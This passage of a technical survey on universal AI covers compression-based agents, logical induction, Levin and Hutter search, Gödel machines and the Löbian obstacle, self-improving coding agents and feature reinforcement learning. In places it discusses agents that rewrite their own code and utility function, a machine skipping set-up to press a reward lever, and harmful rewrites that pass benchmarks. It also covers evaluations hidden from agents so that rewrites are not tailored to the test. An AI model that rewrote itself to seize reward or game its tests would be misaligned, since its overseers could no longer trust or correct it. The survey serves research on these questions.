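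The mixture uses an older compression method called context tree weighting. In each context, a tree counts the zeros and ones that have followed. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it gives a 1 the probability (*b* + 1/2)/(*a* + *b* + 1). Suppose the data are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, preceded by a 0. A tree that ignores the context gives these six bits a probability of 5/1,024, or about 0.005. A tree that uses the last bit counts three ones after a 0 and three zeros after a 1. Each set of three has probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16, so the data have probability 25/256, or about 0.098. If the two trees start with equal weights, the second now has about 95% of the total weight.

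There are 458,330 trees of depth up to five, but they share most of their parts, so the method updates the whole mixture for each new bit by changing only six counters and their associated probabilities. The agent's version of the method treats the agent's actions as given and predicts only the percepts.

The longer paper, *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), describes tests on small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker, a version of Pac-Man with limited vision, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeats rock after winning with it. The agent started each game without knowing the rules. It came close to optimal play in the small games. In Pac-Man it improved a great deal but still played far from perfectly.

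These tests showed that the theory could guide the design of a working agent, but the agent is universal only in a weak sense. A context tree cannot use anything before its window of recent bits, and it cannot count or do arithmetic. In 2022 Samuel Yang-Zhao, Tianyu Wang and Ng replaced recent bits with logical statements about the history, and tested their agent on controlling an epidemic in a large contact network. Others have trained neural networks on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction.

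### Logical induction

A computable reasoner is also uncertain about the results of calculations it has not finished. Bayesian probability theory does not cover this, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed the problem in 2016 with logical induction.

The logical induction algorithm assigns prices between 0 and 1 to mathematical statements every day. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so its price serves as a probability. A trader is an efficient program that buys and sells shares at these prices. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, for example, a trader could make unlimited profits by repeatedly buying at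 0.4 and selling at 0.6. Prices that satisfy the criterion must therefore converge.

To set the prices, the algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, gives each a limited budget and combines their orders. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit, which a fixed-point theorem guarantees exist. The resulting beliefs become logically consistent in the limit. If a sequence of digits looks random to every efficient program, the price of "the nth digit is 7" approaches 1/10 for digits that the algorithm has not yet calculated. When the statements describe a sequence of observed bits, the limiting prices give every string at least a constant fraction of its probability under M.

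Logical induction does not contradict Putnam's argument, because its daily prices are computable but their limit is not. The algorithm is far slower than the traders it protects against, and it guarantees little about its prices on any particular day. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) studies the limits of computable methods that assign probabilities to statements of arithmetic. Logical induction is also a theory of belief, so it needs a separate account of action before it can define an agent.

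### No best computable agent

No computable agent is the best when agents are ranked by their average value under AIXI's own mixture, with discounting over an infinite future. No computable agent is exactly optimal, but one that stores a large enough table of AIXI's early actions can come arbitrarily close, so for every computable agent there is a better one.

A limit on program length makes the number of candidate programs finite, so a best one exists. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a definition based on this idea, bounded optimality, which picks the best program for a given machine and class of environments. But which program is best depends on the machine and on how the environments are weighted, and the definition does not provide a feasible way to find it.

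Avoiding those weights would require a guarantee against every rival in every world. The speed prior and logical induction offer such guarantees against efficient rivals, but both need much more computation than those rivals do. Legg's argument shows that this advantage is unavoidable. For any predictor, there is a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of what it predicts. A rival with nearly the same resources can predict that sequence perfectly by running the predictor and flipping its output. No predictor can therefore match all rivals of its own size and speed, and the same applies to agents, since they must predict their rewards. Comparing computable agents with equal resources requires averaging over worlds, and researchers have not agreed on the weights, so "optimal among computable agents" still has no accepted definition.

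## Can a problem solver be provably optimal and improve itself?

Ranking agents requires averaging over worlds, but many problems allow a simpler standard, the time a program takes to reach a correct answer. By this standard, a single algorithm can nearly match the best program for each problem of a certain kind.

### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin found such an algorithm for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a fraction 2^(−ℓ(p)) of the computing time, where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. It checks each answer a program prints and stops at the first correct one.

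Suppose a 20-bit program can factor the number, and that running it and checking its answer takes a millisecond. Levin search gives the program one in every 2^20 steps, so it finds the factors within 2^20 milliseconds, or about 17 minutes. For a 40-bit program, the limit is 35 years. The slowdown factor for a program p of ℓ(p) bits is 2^ℓ(p), which does not depend on the size of the number. Computer scientists who ignore constant factors therefore consider Levin search optimal.

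The simplest version of the search numbers the programs and runs program 1 at every second step, program 2 at every second remaining step, and so on. The order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. A refined version gives more time to programs whose numbers have short descriptions. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) points out that the simple version is slower than the refined one by at most a constant factor, because the refined version is a program on the list.

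Levin search is of little use when checking a solution is slow. As far as Hutter knew, checking the product of two matrices took as long as computing it with the best methods. The search also fails for an agent with a single life, because testing one policy would use up that life.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's 2002 algorithm checks programs instead of answers. It starts from a program p\* that solves the problem, perhaps very slowly, and it looks for proofs that other programs do the same job faster. Given an input x, it runs three processes in parallel:

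1. Process A, with 10% of the computing time, goes through all proofs in a formal system. When a proof shows that a program p always gives the same result as p\* and never takes more than t(x) steps, A adds the pair (p, t) to a list.
2. Process B, also with 10%, calculates the time bounds t(x) for the actual input. It gives each pair on the list a share of 2^(−ℓ(p)−ℓ(t)) of its time, and it records which program has the lowest bound so far.
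3. Process C, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. It starts each round from the beginning with whichever program is then the best, and the whole algorithm stops when one of them finishes.

For every program p that has a proof of this kind, the total time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c

The first term is the time spent running p. The rounds of process C double in length, so the round that is long enough for p may have up to 2t(x) steps, and the earlier rounds together add about as many. These 4t(x) steps take 5t(x) units of time because C gets only 80% of the computation time. Hutter could reduce the factor to just above 4 by giving C a larger share.

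The second term is the time taken by process B, with d = 40 · 2^(ℓ(p)+ℓ(t)). For large inputs this term is usually small compared with the first, because a bound such as n³ takes very few steps to calculate. The constant c is the time taken to find the proof. If the proof has L bits, c is about 40 · 2^(L+1) times the number of steps needed to check a proof of that length, which grows like L². Neither d nor c depends on x.

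For example, the standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, and faster methods take about a constant times n^2.81 steps. Nobody knows whether a method with about n² log n steps exists. If one does, and its correctness and speed can be proved, Hutter's algorithm already matches its speed to within a factor of five for large n. This doesn't contradict Manuel Blum's theorem that some problems have no fastest program, because Hutter's bound covers only programs with such proofs.

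The constant c makes the algorithm useless in practice. A proof of 1,000 bits would fit on two lines of text, but finding it this way takes more than 10^302 steps. Hutter called his bounds on the constants "tremendous". On any realistic input, process C would finish running p\* long before process A found anything useful, so the user would get the original slow program, taking up to five times as long.

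### Reusing earlier solutions

Both searches start from scratch with every new problem. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) works through a series of problems and stores every program that solves one. Later programs can call a stored program, or copy and edit it. OOPS spends half of its time on programs that begin with the most recently stored solution and the other half on new ones (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*).

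Suppose a new problem can be solved by a 40-bit program written from scratch, or by a program that calls an earlier solution and needs only 10 additional bits. Levin search may take 2^40, or about a trillion, times the running time of the 40-bit program. OOPS takes at most about 8 × 2^10, or 8,000, times the running time of the shorter program. If the earlier solutions don't help, OOPS is at most 8 times slower than Levin search.

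Schmidhuber calls this property bias-optimality. An n-bias-optimal search takes at most nT/P in total to find any solution that has prior probability P and takes time T to run and test. For OOPS, n is 8. *The New AI* emphasises that this standard accounts for large constant slowdowns, which the usual standard ignores. But OOPS must still test its candidates, so it does not suit an agent with one life either.

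### The Gödel machine

Levin's and Hutter's searches cannot change their own procedures, so they cannot remove their slowdowns. Schmidhuber estimated that these slowdowns typically far exceed a factor of 10^1000. His Gödel machine can rewrite all of its software, including the part that looks for rewrites. It starts with two programs running side by side. The solver acts in the world and can be any existing method, such as AIXItl. The proof searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite would be useful.

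The proofs start from axioms that describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher
- whatever the designers know about the environment, for example that it follows a computable probability distribution
- the rewards, the costs of actions and computing time, and the utility function, which is usually the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life
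- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory.

The software can contain a description of itself without an infinite regress, since a program can print its own text.

The proof searcher tests programs that write proofs, and it shares its time among them as Levin search does. A short program can write a long proof, so this method can be much faster than checking all proofs in order of length. The programs can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording the current contents of the memory, so they cannot insert an invalid step.

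The search succeeds when it proves a target theorem about some replacement program s:

u(switch to s at time t₁) > u(keep running the present software at time t₁)

Here u is the utility, and t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem takes time. At t₁ the machine hands control to s, which may rewrite anything except the hardware, even the utility function. But the machine adopts a new utility function only if it has proved that doing so is better according to the old one.

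Schmidhuber argues that every such rewrite is globally optimal, because continuing to run the present software includes continuing to search. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and receives a reward of 1 per step. Rewrite A would raise the reward to 2 per step. If the search continues, it will find rewrite B after 200 steps, and B will raise the reward to 3 per step. Continuing therefore yields 200 × 1 + 800 × 3 = 2,600. If A deletes the proof searcher, switching to A yields only 1,000 × 2 = 2,000, so the target theorem is false and the machine waits. If A leaves the searcher running, switching yields 200 × 2 + 800 × 3 = 2,800, and the machine should switch at once.

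"Globally optimal" here means better than waiting for anything the present searcher would find later, so programs it would never find are not considered. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they must also be true, because consistent axioms can still misdescribe the environment and so lead to a harmful rewrite. Given these assumptions, the guarantee depends little on the machine's design. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) transfers it to a different self-improving program by giving that program axioms and a utility function.

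The machine is not guaranteed to find a target theorem, and Schmidhuber showed that whether it does depends on the task. Suppose that the solver is AIXItl, which has a long set-up phase without reward, and that pressing a lever always gives the highest possible reward. A short proof then shows that the machine should stop the set-up and press the lever. In other environments no target theorem has a proof, so the machine keeps its original solver forever. Schmidhuber did not think this should worry us, because people cannot do much either when no proof exists. But people often try out changes and adopt the ones that seem to work, without proving that they are improvements.

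### Attempts to build one

In 2011 Schmidhuber and Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in his group, reported on a virtual machine that could run a first implementation. Steunebrink described the state of the project in the interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013). His system, Sleight, lets a running program inspect and change its own code, its variables and its record of unfinished function calls. Sleight splits the work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them, so a program on an ordinary desktop computer has about 50 million opportunities per second to examine itself.

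Steunebrink considered the problem of self-inspection solved, but the Gödel machine was unfinished. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs programs, so that a program inside the system could reason about them. He also wondered how well existing theorem provers would handle code that contained the prover and was running during the proof. He did not expect anyone could simply start a Gödel machine and wait for results, so he also worked on systems that people would teach, test and correct as they grew. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation remained out of reach until powerful language models arrived, and the systems built on those models no longer require proofs.

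### The Löbian obstacle

Steunebrink mentioned one difficulty that better engineering might not remove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had described it earlier in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove in a formal theory T and considers building a successor that does the same. It cannot work out everything the successor will do, so it would like to argue that the successor will act only on what T proves, and that whatever T proves is true. For this, T must prove statements of the form "if T proves φ, then φ".

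Löb proved in 1955 that T can prove such a statement only if it also proves φ itself. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ.
3. This is equivalent to saying that adding "φ is false" to T leads to no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this strength can do that. Adding "φ is false" to T therefore does lead to a contradiction, which means that T proves φ.

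*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works out the consequences for an agent that departs from its default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. If T could prove that everything a successor proves in T is true, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every action available to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default, whatever that default is.

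They also describe the procrastination paradox, a failure that does not depend on the details of formal logic. An agent wants someone to press a button eventually and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a sound argument that the button will still get pressed later. Waiting seems harmless, so it waits. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory cannot prove that its next self reasons soundly, so it presses the button itself. For the same reason, it cannot approve a harmless rewrite of itself.

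Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the obstacle twice. A Gödel machine cannot prove that a new machine with the same axioms is consistent. It has the same problem when it evaluates its present self, which it must do to compare a rewrite with staying as it is. If its axioms were inconsistent, it might later "prove" anything and adopt an optimal policy by luck. Since it cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that the rewrite is better.

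This argument does not apply to the lever example, because pressing the lever gives the maximum reward, which no later luck could exceed. It also does not contradict Schmidhuber's theorem, which covers only rewrites that have a proof. But he expected some proofs to be easy, such as a proof that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth a small delay, and the argument casts doubt even on those.

### Ways round the obstacle

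One remedy is to let each successor use a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is ordinary set theory and each theory Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the axiom that everything Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, but after seven rewrites the agent reaches T₀ and has to stop.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each Tₙ proves that the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true, but only for statements of the form "at every time, P holds", where a computer can check P at any given time. "The AI does not destroy the world up to time t", for every t, is such a statement if the environment is computable. Claims about discounted reward can also take this form, because to show that one action is at least as good as another, it is enough to compare the rewards up to each finite time and add the largest reward that could still follow. An agent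 with these theories can approve rewrites indefinitely, but Fallenstein and Soares could not apply the method to Gödel machines.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a probabilistic logic that avoids the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein showed that it is subject to the procrastination paradox. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he did not prove that such agents would preserve their properties when they build successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. They use versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations.

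### Testing instead of proving

The recent systems named after the Gödel machine are coding agents. Each consists of a fixed language model and a program around it that supplies tools and organises the work. The agent improves itself by editing this program, and benchmark tests take the place of proofs. The two most common benchmarks are SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

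*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent examines the records of its test runs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the resulting child on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. It keeps every child that can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent.

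Over one run of about two weeks, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The improvements included an editing tool that could change single lines instead of whole files, and a procedure that made several attempts and picked the best one. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in performance, so a system that accepted only immediate improvements would have missed that agent. Two control versions did worse, one in which the original agent made all the changes and one that kept only the latest agent.

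Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score only weakly predicts the success of its descendants. Their system therefore rates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 4 of 20, while agent B passes 4 of 10 and its descendants pass 14 of 20. A's own score is higher, but its clade has passed 33% of its tests and B's has passed 60%. The system chooses the next parent by Thompson sampling and is more likely to choose B. It also tests agents one task at a time, so it spends little effort on poor ones.

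Wang and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, also proved that a system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it had an exact measure of how good the best future agent in each clade would be. But the theorem assumes that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable and that proofs use no resources. The original machine had to collect its reward in a single life and use some of its own resources to search for proofs, which made its problem much harder. The new system also has only an estimate of each clade's future, based on past test results.

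The new method's best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks (56.7%), while the better of two earlier methods solved 32 (53.3%). With 60 tasks, chance alone typically shifts a score by about six percentage points, which is more than the difference between the two methods.

In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the evidence on which the edits are based. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at a time. Their system can also show it several of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. They compared it with Wang and colleagues' system under the same budget.

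| System | Language model | Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | o3-mini | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
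| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |

The Darwin scores cannot be compared with the others because the language models and tasks differ. The Mendel system leads by three tasks on SWE-bench, but its lead on Polyglot is too large to be plausibly due to chance in the choice of tasks. Gains on one benchmark do not always carry over to another. When Liu and colleagues tested the Polyglot-evolved agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, the Mendel agent raised the score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley agent lowered it to 13.3%.

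Other successors change what the system can edit or how it checks the edits. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine as a system in which an agent that reviews the code evolves together with the one that writes it. Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the edits. In the Darwin system, the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive were fixed, whereas a Gödel machine can rewrite everything. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), AIDE² keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from the agent, which makes it harder to tailor the rewrite to the test.

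All these systems give up the guarantee that a rewrite is better, over the rest of the machine's life, than continuing without it. A test measures only how an agent did on a sample of tasks, and Liu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that an edit is correct or useful in general. But the systems avoid the Löbian obstacle, because nobody has to prove that a successor reasons soundly. They can also adopt useful changes without a proof that they help.

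The loss matters most for rare or irreversible failures. A change that causes harm only in situations outside the benchmark passes the test, and later generations inherit it. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify such faults. A proof could in principle rule out a disastrous rewrite before it runs, whereas testing requires running it. Zhang's and Liu's teams therefore kept their agents in isolated environments.

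## Can an agent learn its own states from raw history?

An agent with a single life never has the same history twice, because every percept lengthens it, so the agent cannot repeat a task from the same starting point and compare the results. AIXI deals with this by weighing all programs that reproduce the whole history, which no computer can do. Practical reinforcement learning treats many moments as the same situation, called a state, and learns what tends to follow each state. An engineer usually chooses the states, but Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the agent should work them out for itself.

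### From histories to states

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the latest action. With 10 states and 4 actions, an agent has 40 state-action pairs to learn. It can count the outcomes of each action in each state, then calculate the best policy with Bellman's equations.

A feature map φ assigns a state s = φ(h) to every history h. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the board position is a sufficient state. For moving objects, the last two positions are enough because they give the velocity. For a row of slot machines, the agent needs only the number of wins and losses on each. A map that keeps the whole history loses no information, but its states never repeat, so the agent cannot learn from them.

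Hutter's criterion for a good map is how briefly one can describe the agent's experience in terms of its states. Take a list of n symbols of m possible kinds. Its code length is about

n · H + ((m − 1)/2) · log₂ n

where H is the entropy of the observed frequencies, in bits per symbol. The first term pays for the symbols and the second for the frequencies, to the accuracy that n observations allow. The cost of a map on a history is then

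Cost(φ | h) = CL(states | actions) + CL(rewards | states, actions) + CL(φ)

where CL stands for code length. To code the states, one makes a separate list for each state and action of the states that came next. To code the rewards, one makes a list for each transition. The last term penalises complicated maps, and one can drop it when all candidates are simple.

Both main terms are necessary. A map with a single state needs no bits to code the states, but it hides any pattern in the rewards. A very detailed map makes the rewards easy to predict, but coding its states takes many bits.

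Suppose that an agent has only one action, that its observations repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, and that it receives a reward of 1 whenever the last two observations are equal and 0 otherwise. After 32 steps, and ignoring the start, the costs in bits are as follows:

| What the map keeps | Number of states | Cost of states | Cost of rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
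| The last observation | 2 | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| The last two observations | 4 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Whether the last two are equal | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

With the second map, each state occurs 16 times and leads to either state equally often, so its list takes 16 + ½ · log₂ 16 = 18 bits, and the two lists take 36. With the last map, "equal" always leads to "different" and "different" always leads to "equal", so each list takes only the 2 bits for its frequencies. The last map is best because it drops everything about the observations that is irrelevant to the reward.

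The choice of map also depends on how much data there is. In Hutter's example, the observations are coin flips and the last two flips determine the reward. After 16 steps, the code length is 38 bits for a map that keeps no flips and 40 bits for one that keeps the last two. After 64 steps, the lengths are 137 and 112 bits, so the agent switches to the larger map once it has enough experience.

### Searching, planning and exploring

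To find a low-cost map, the agent repeatedly splits a state in two or merges several states into one. Under Hutter's rule, it keeps every change that lowers the cost, and it keeps a change that raises the cost by d bits with probability 2^(−d). In the table, a search that starts from the empty map and remembers one more observation at a time has to pass through the second map, which is 7.5 bits worse. A search that accepted only improvements would never leave the empty map, but Hutter's rule accepts that step about once in 180 attempts.

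Once the agent has a map, it estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from its counts and calculates the best action. To make itself explore, it adds an imaginary state with an enormous reward and pretends that every action in every state has led there once. After 9 real attempts at an action in a state, the agent estimates a 1 in 10 chance that the action leads to the imaginary state. After 999 attempts the estimate is 1 in 1,000, so the imaginary reward gives the agent much less reason to try the action again.

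Hutter was not certain that his criterion was right. The agent needs states only to predict rewards, so counting the code length of the states may penalise large maps too heavily. He also derived a version that averages over all possible state sequences and counts only the code length of the rewards and the model, but he left open whether minimising it was correct.

### Irrelevant observations

Item 5i of the 2009 list is the question of how well AIXI handles complex but irrelevant observations. Hutter called an input irrelevant if it is statistically independent of all future observations and rewards. Noise from a computable source does not harm Solomonoff induction, and he expected the same for AIXI. The difficult case is an irrelevant input that no computable distribution describes. The theorem on selected bits makes it plausible that a suitable universal agent could still learn the useful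 part, but the theorem covers prediction without noise and does not address actions.

Feature reinforcement learning avoids the problem by not modelling the observations. Suppose each observation in the example also contains a random bit. A map that keeps this bit along with "equal or different" gives a code length of about 58 bits, while the map that ignores it still gives 8. The method can also discard information that Hutter's definition counts as relevant. For example, scenes on a television help to predict later scenes, but an agent can ignore them if its rewards are unrelated to the programme.

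This advantage depends on the available maps. Early implementations used context trees, also called suffix trees, which take the most recent part of the history as the state. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Q-learning for history-based reinforcement learning*, pointed out that one can reconstruct the observations from such a tree's states. Coding the states then means coding every observation, including the random bits.

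They therefore replaced the cost with one based on value. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves this estimate towards a target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The new cost is the sum of the squared differences between estimate and target, plus a penalty proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. If the state includes a random bit that does not affect future reward, the penalty increases but the differences do not change in the long run.

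### What the theory guarantees

*Consistency of Feature Markov Processes* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2010) proved that a cost of the original kind eventually selects a best map, but only for predicting a sequence. The proof assumes a finite set of maps and an ergodic sequence, in which the frequency of every pattern settles to a fixed value. A worse map falls behind by a fixed number of bits per step. At 0.01 bits per step, it is 1,000 bits behind after 100,000 steps. The penalty for extra states grows much more slowly, typically like the logarithm of the number of steps, so a worse map eventually has the higher total cost even if it has fewer states.

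These assumptions are harder to satisfy for an agent that acts, because its changing policy influences the frequencies. Hutter and Sunehag discussed this case only briefly. Daswani and colleagues sketched the same argument for their value-based cost and conceded that their agent might violate the argument's conditions, since its policy keeps changing.

### Experiments

*Feature Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) reported the first tests. The agent takes 5,000 random actions, searches for a context tree with a low cost and then continues with Q-learning. It runs ten searches in parallel to avoid getting stuck on a poor map. Some searches are more likely than others to accept a worse map, and the searches exchange results.

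| Task | Difficulty | States found | Result compared with MC-AIXI-CTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | The agent never sees where it is | 34 | Both optimal after 5,000 steps |
| Tiger | Unreliable evidence about which door is safe | 39 | Equal from step 10,000 |
| Cheese maze | Different cells look the same | 43 | Slightly worse at first, equal from step 10,000 |
| Kuhn poker | The opponent's card is hidden | 89 | Comparable |

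In the tiger task, one door hides gold worth 10 and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The agent loses 1 each time it listens, and listening indicates the door with the gold 85% of the time. Opening the indicated door after a single listen loses 6.5 on average. If two listens agree, they are right 97% of the time, and opening that door gains 6.7 on average. The agent therefore has to remember earlier sounds. It learned to listen twice, and a third time if the first two results disagreed.

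The new agent did better than two older methods, U-tree and Active-LZ, and finished in minutes, while MC-AIXI-CTW, the context-tree approximation of AIXI, needed hours. Picking a single good map was thus almost as effective on these tasks as averaging over all the maps. But the tasks are tiny and require only a short memory.

A context tree must be very deep to use information from long ago. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees*, let branches lead back to earlier nodes, so that a map can skip a long uneventful stretch. Their agent matched the earlier one on tasks that require only short memory. It beat methods based on LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory, on T-Maze, in which a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end.

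In 2012 Nguyen, Sunehag and Hutter tried a larger problem, the version of Pac-Man with limited vision. Their new agent was competitive, but its context trees used so much memory that the agent had to discard them regularly and build new ones from only recent experience. The agent with the value-based cost later earned about as much reward on this problem as MC-AIXI-CTW, using less than half the computing time and one thirty-sixth of the memory.

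### States that need not be Markov

The original cost function favors maps whose states form a Markov decision process, at least approximately. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) proved that a weaker condition is enough, namely that all histories h that share a state have the same Q\*(h, a) for every action a. Here Q\*(h, a) is the expected discounted reward of an agent that takes action a after history h and then acts optimally.

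Suppose that the discount factor is 0.5 and that a map has two states, Low with value 2/3 and High with value 4/3. The histories in Low are of two kinds:

- After the first kind, the agent receives 0 and always moves to High. The value is 0 + 0.5 × 4/3 = 2/3.
- After the second kind, it receives 1/6 and moves to Low or High with equal probability. The value is 1/6 + 0.5 × 1 = 2/3.

The process is not Markov, because the chance of moving to High depends on more than the state. An agent that treats it as Markov will mix the two kinds. If they are equally common, the agent finds an average reward of 1/12 and a probability of 3/4 of moving to High. It then calculates a value of 1/12 + 0.5 × (1/4 × 2/3 + 3/4 × 4/3) = 2/3, which is correct. Any other proportions give the same value.

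The general proof follows the example. After each history, Q\* equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of what comes next. If Q\* depends only on the state, averaging this equation over all histories in a state, with any weights, leaves the left side unchanged. The result is the same kind of equation for an artificial Markov process with averaged probabilities. That equation has only one solution, so the artificial process has the same optimal values and policy as the real one.

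The result also holds approximately. If the values of Q\* within a state differ by at most ε, the policy from the artificial process loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the optimal policy. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so total discounted reward can reach 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a possible 10.

This leads to a bound on the number of states for every environment, however complicated. Round each Q\*(h, a) to a grid and give two histories the same state if all their rounded values agree. To lose at most ε′, an agent with A actions needs no more than

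( 3 / (ε′ (1 − γ)³) )^A

states. For γ = 0.9, ε′ = 0.1 and two actions, that is 900 million. The number is large, but it does not depend on the size of the observations or the complexity of the world. With four actions it rises to about 10^18.

Hutter hoped to avoid this exponential growth by grouping histories only by their best action and optimal value. Merging histories that have the same best action but very different values can lead the agent to prefer a worse action. Suppose action α yields 1/6 in situation 1 and 1 in situation 2, and always leads to situation 1. Action β yields 0 in situation 1 and 1/2 in situation 2, and leads to either situation with equal probability. For an agent that counts only the next reward, α is better in both situations. But if a map merges them, repeating α yields 1/6 per step and repeating β yields 1/4 on average, so the agent learns to prefer β. When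 the values are exactly equal, the grouping preserves the optimal policy. Hutter could not prove that the resulting policy is close to optimal when the values are only nearly equal, and he listed this as an open problem.

In *Exact Reduction of Huge Action Spaces in General Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sultan Majeed and Hutter handle many actions another way, by splitting each action into a series of yes-or-no choices. An agent with 1,024 actions then makes ten choices in a row, and the discount factor rises from 0.9 per action to about 0.99 per choice so that the total discount stays the same. For ε′ = 0.1, Hutter's bound falls from 30,000^1,024 to around 10^15, but the agent has to plan ten times as many steps ahead.

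In 2018, Majeed and Hutter also proved that Q-learning converges to the optimal values in non-Markov processes if Q\* depends on the history only through the state. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Majeed's doctoral thesis, tests this result on two processes, one that Hutter had used to illustrate his theorem and one with three visible states and infinitely many hidden ones. Q-learning found the correct values in both. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) gives conditions under which Q-learning converges in ergodic non-Markov settings, though not necessarily to an optimal limit. Earlier work had shown that the limit is close to optimal when states consist of the last few observations and a condition holds that makes older information less important.

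### Why progress slowed

The search for maps becomes difficult very quickly. With two actions and two observations, there are 677 context trees that look back over two cycles and about 210 billion that look back over three. The states are also only labels, so the agent cannot transfer what it learns about one state to a similar one. Hutter warned in 2009 that such maps would suit only very simple tasks, and planned a second version in which each state is a list of features. But the agent then also has to learn how the features influence one another, and finding the best structure for these influences is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known.

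In *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field's first five years, Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2014) reported successes on a wide variety of toy problems and named Atari video games as the next challenge. They were training an agent to imitate a planner that could try out moves in the game's simulator. Daswani later identified large observation spaces and long-term dependencies as the main difficulties with suffix trees.

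In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published a neural network that had learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image. Its designers chose the first feature map by hand, which was to use the last four frames as input. The network learned further features by gradient descent, which adjusts millions of parameters at once instead of testing one map after another. Its success probably drew more attention away from explicit searches for maps than any flaw in the theory did.

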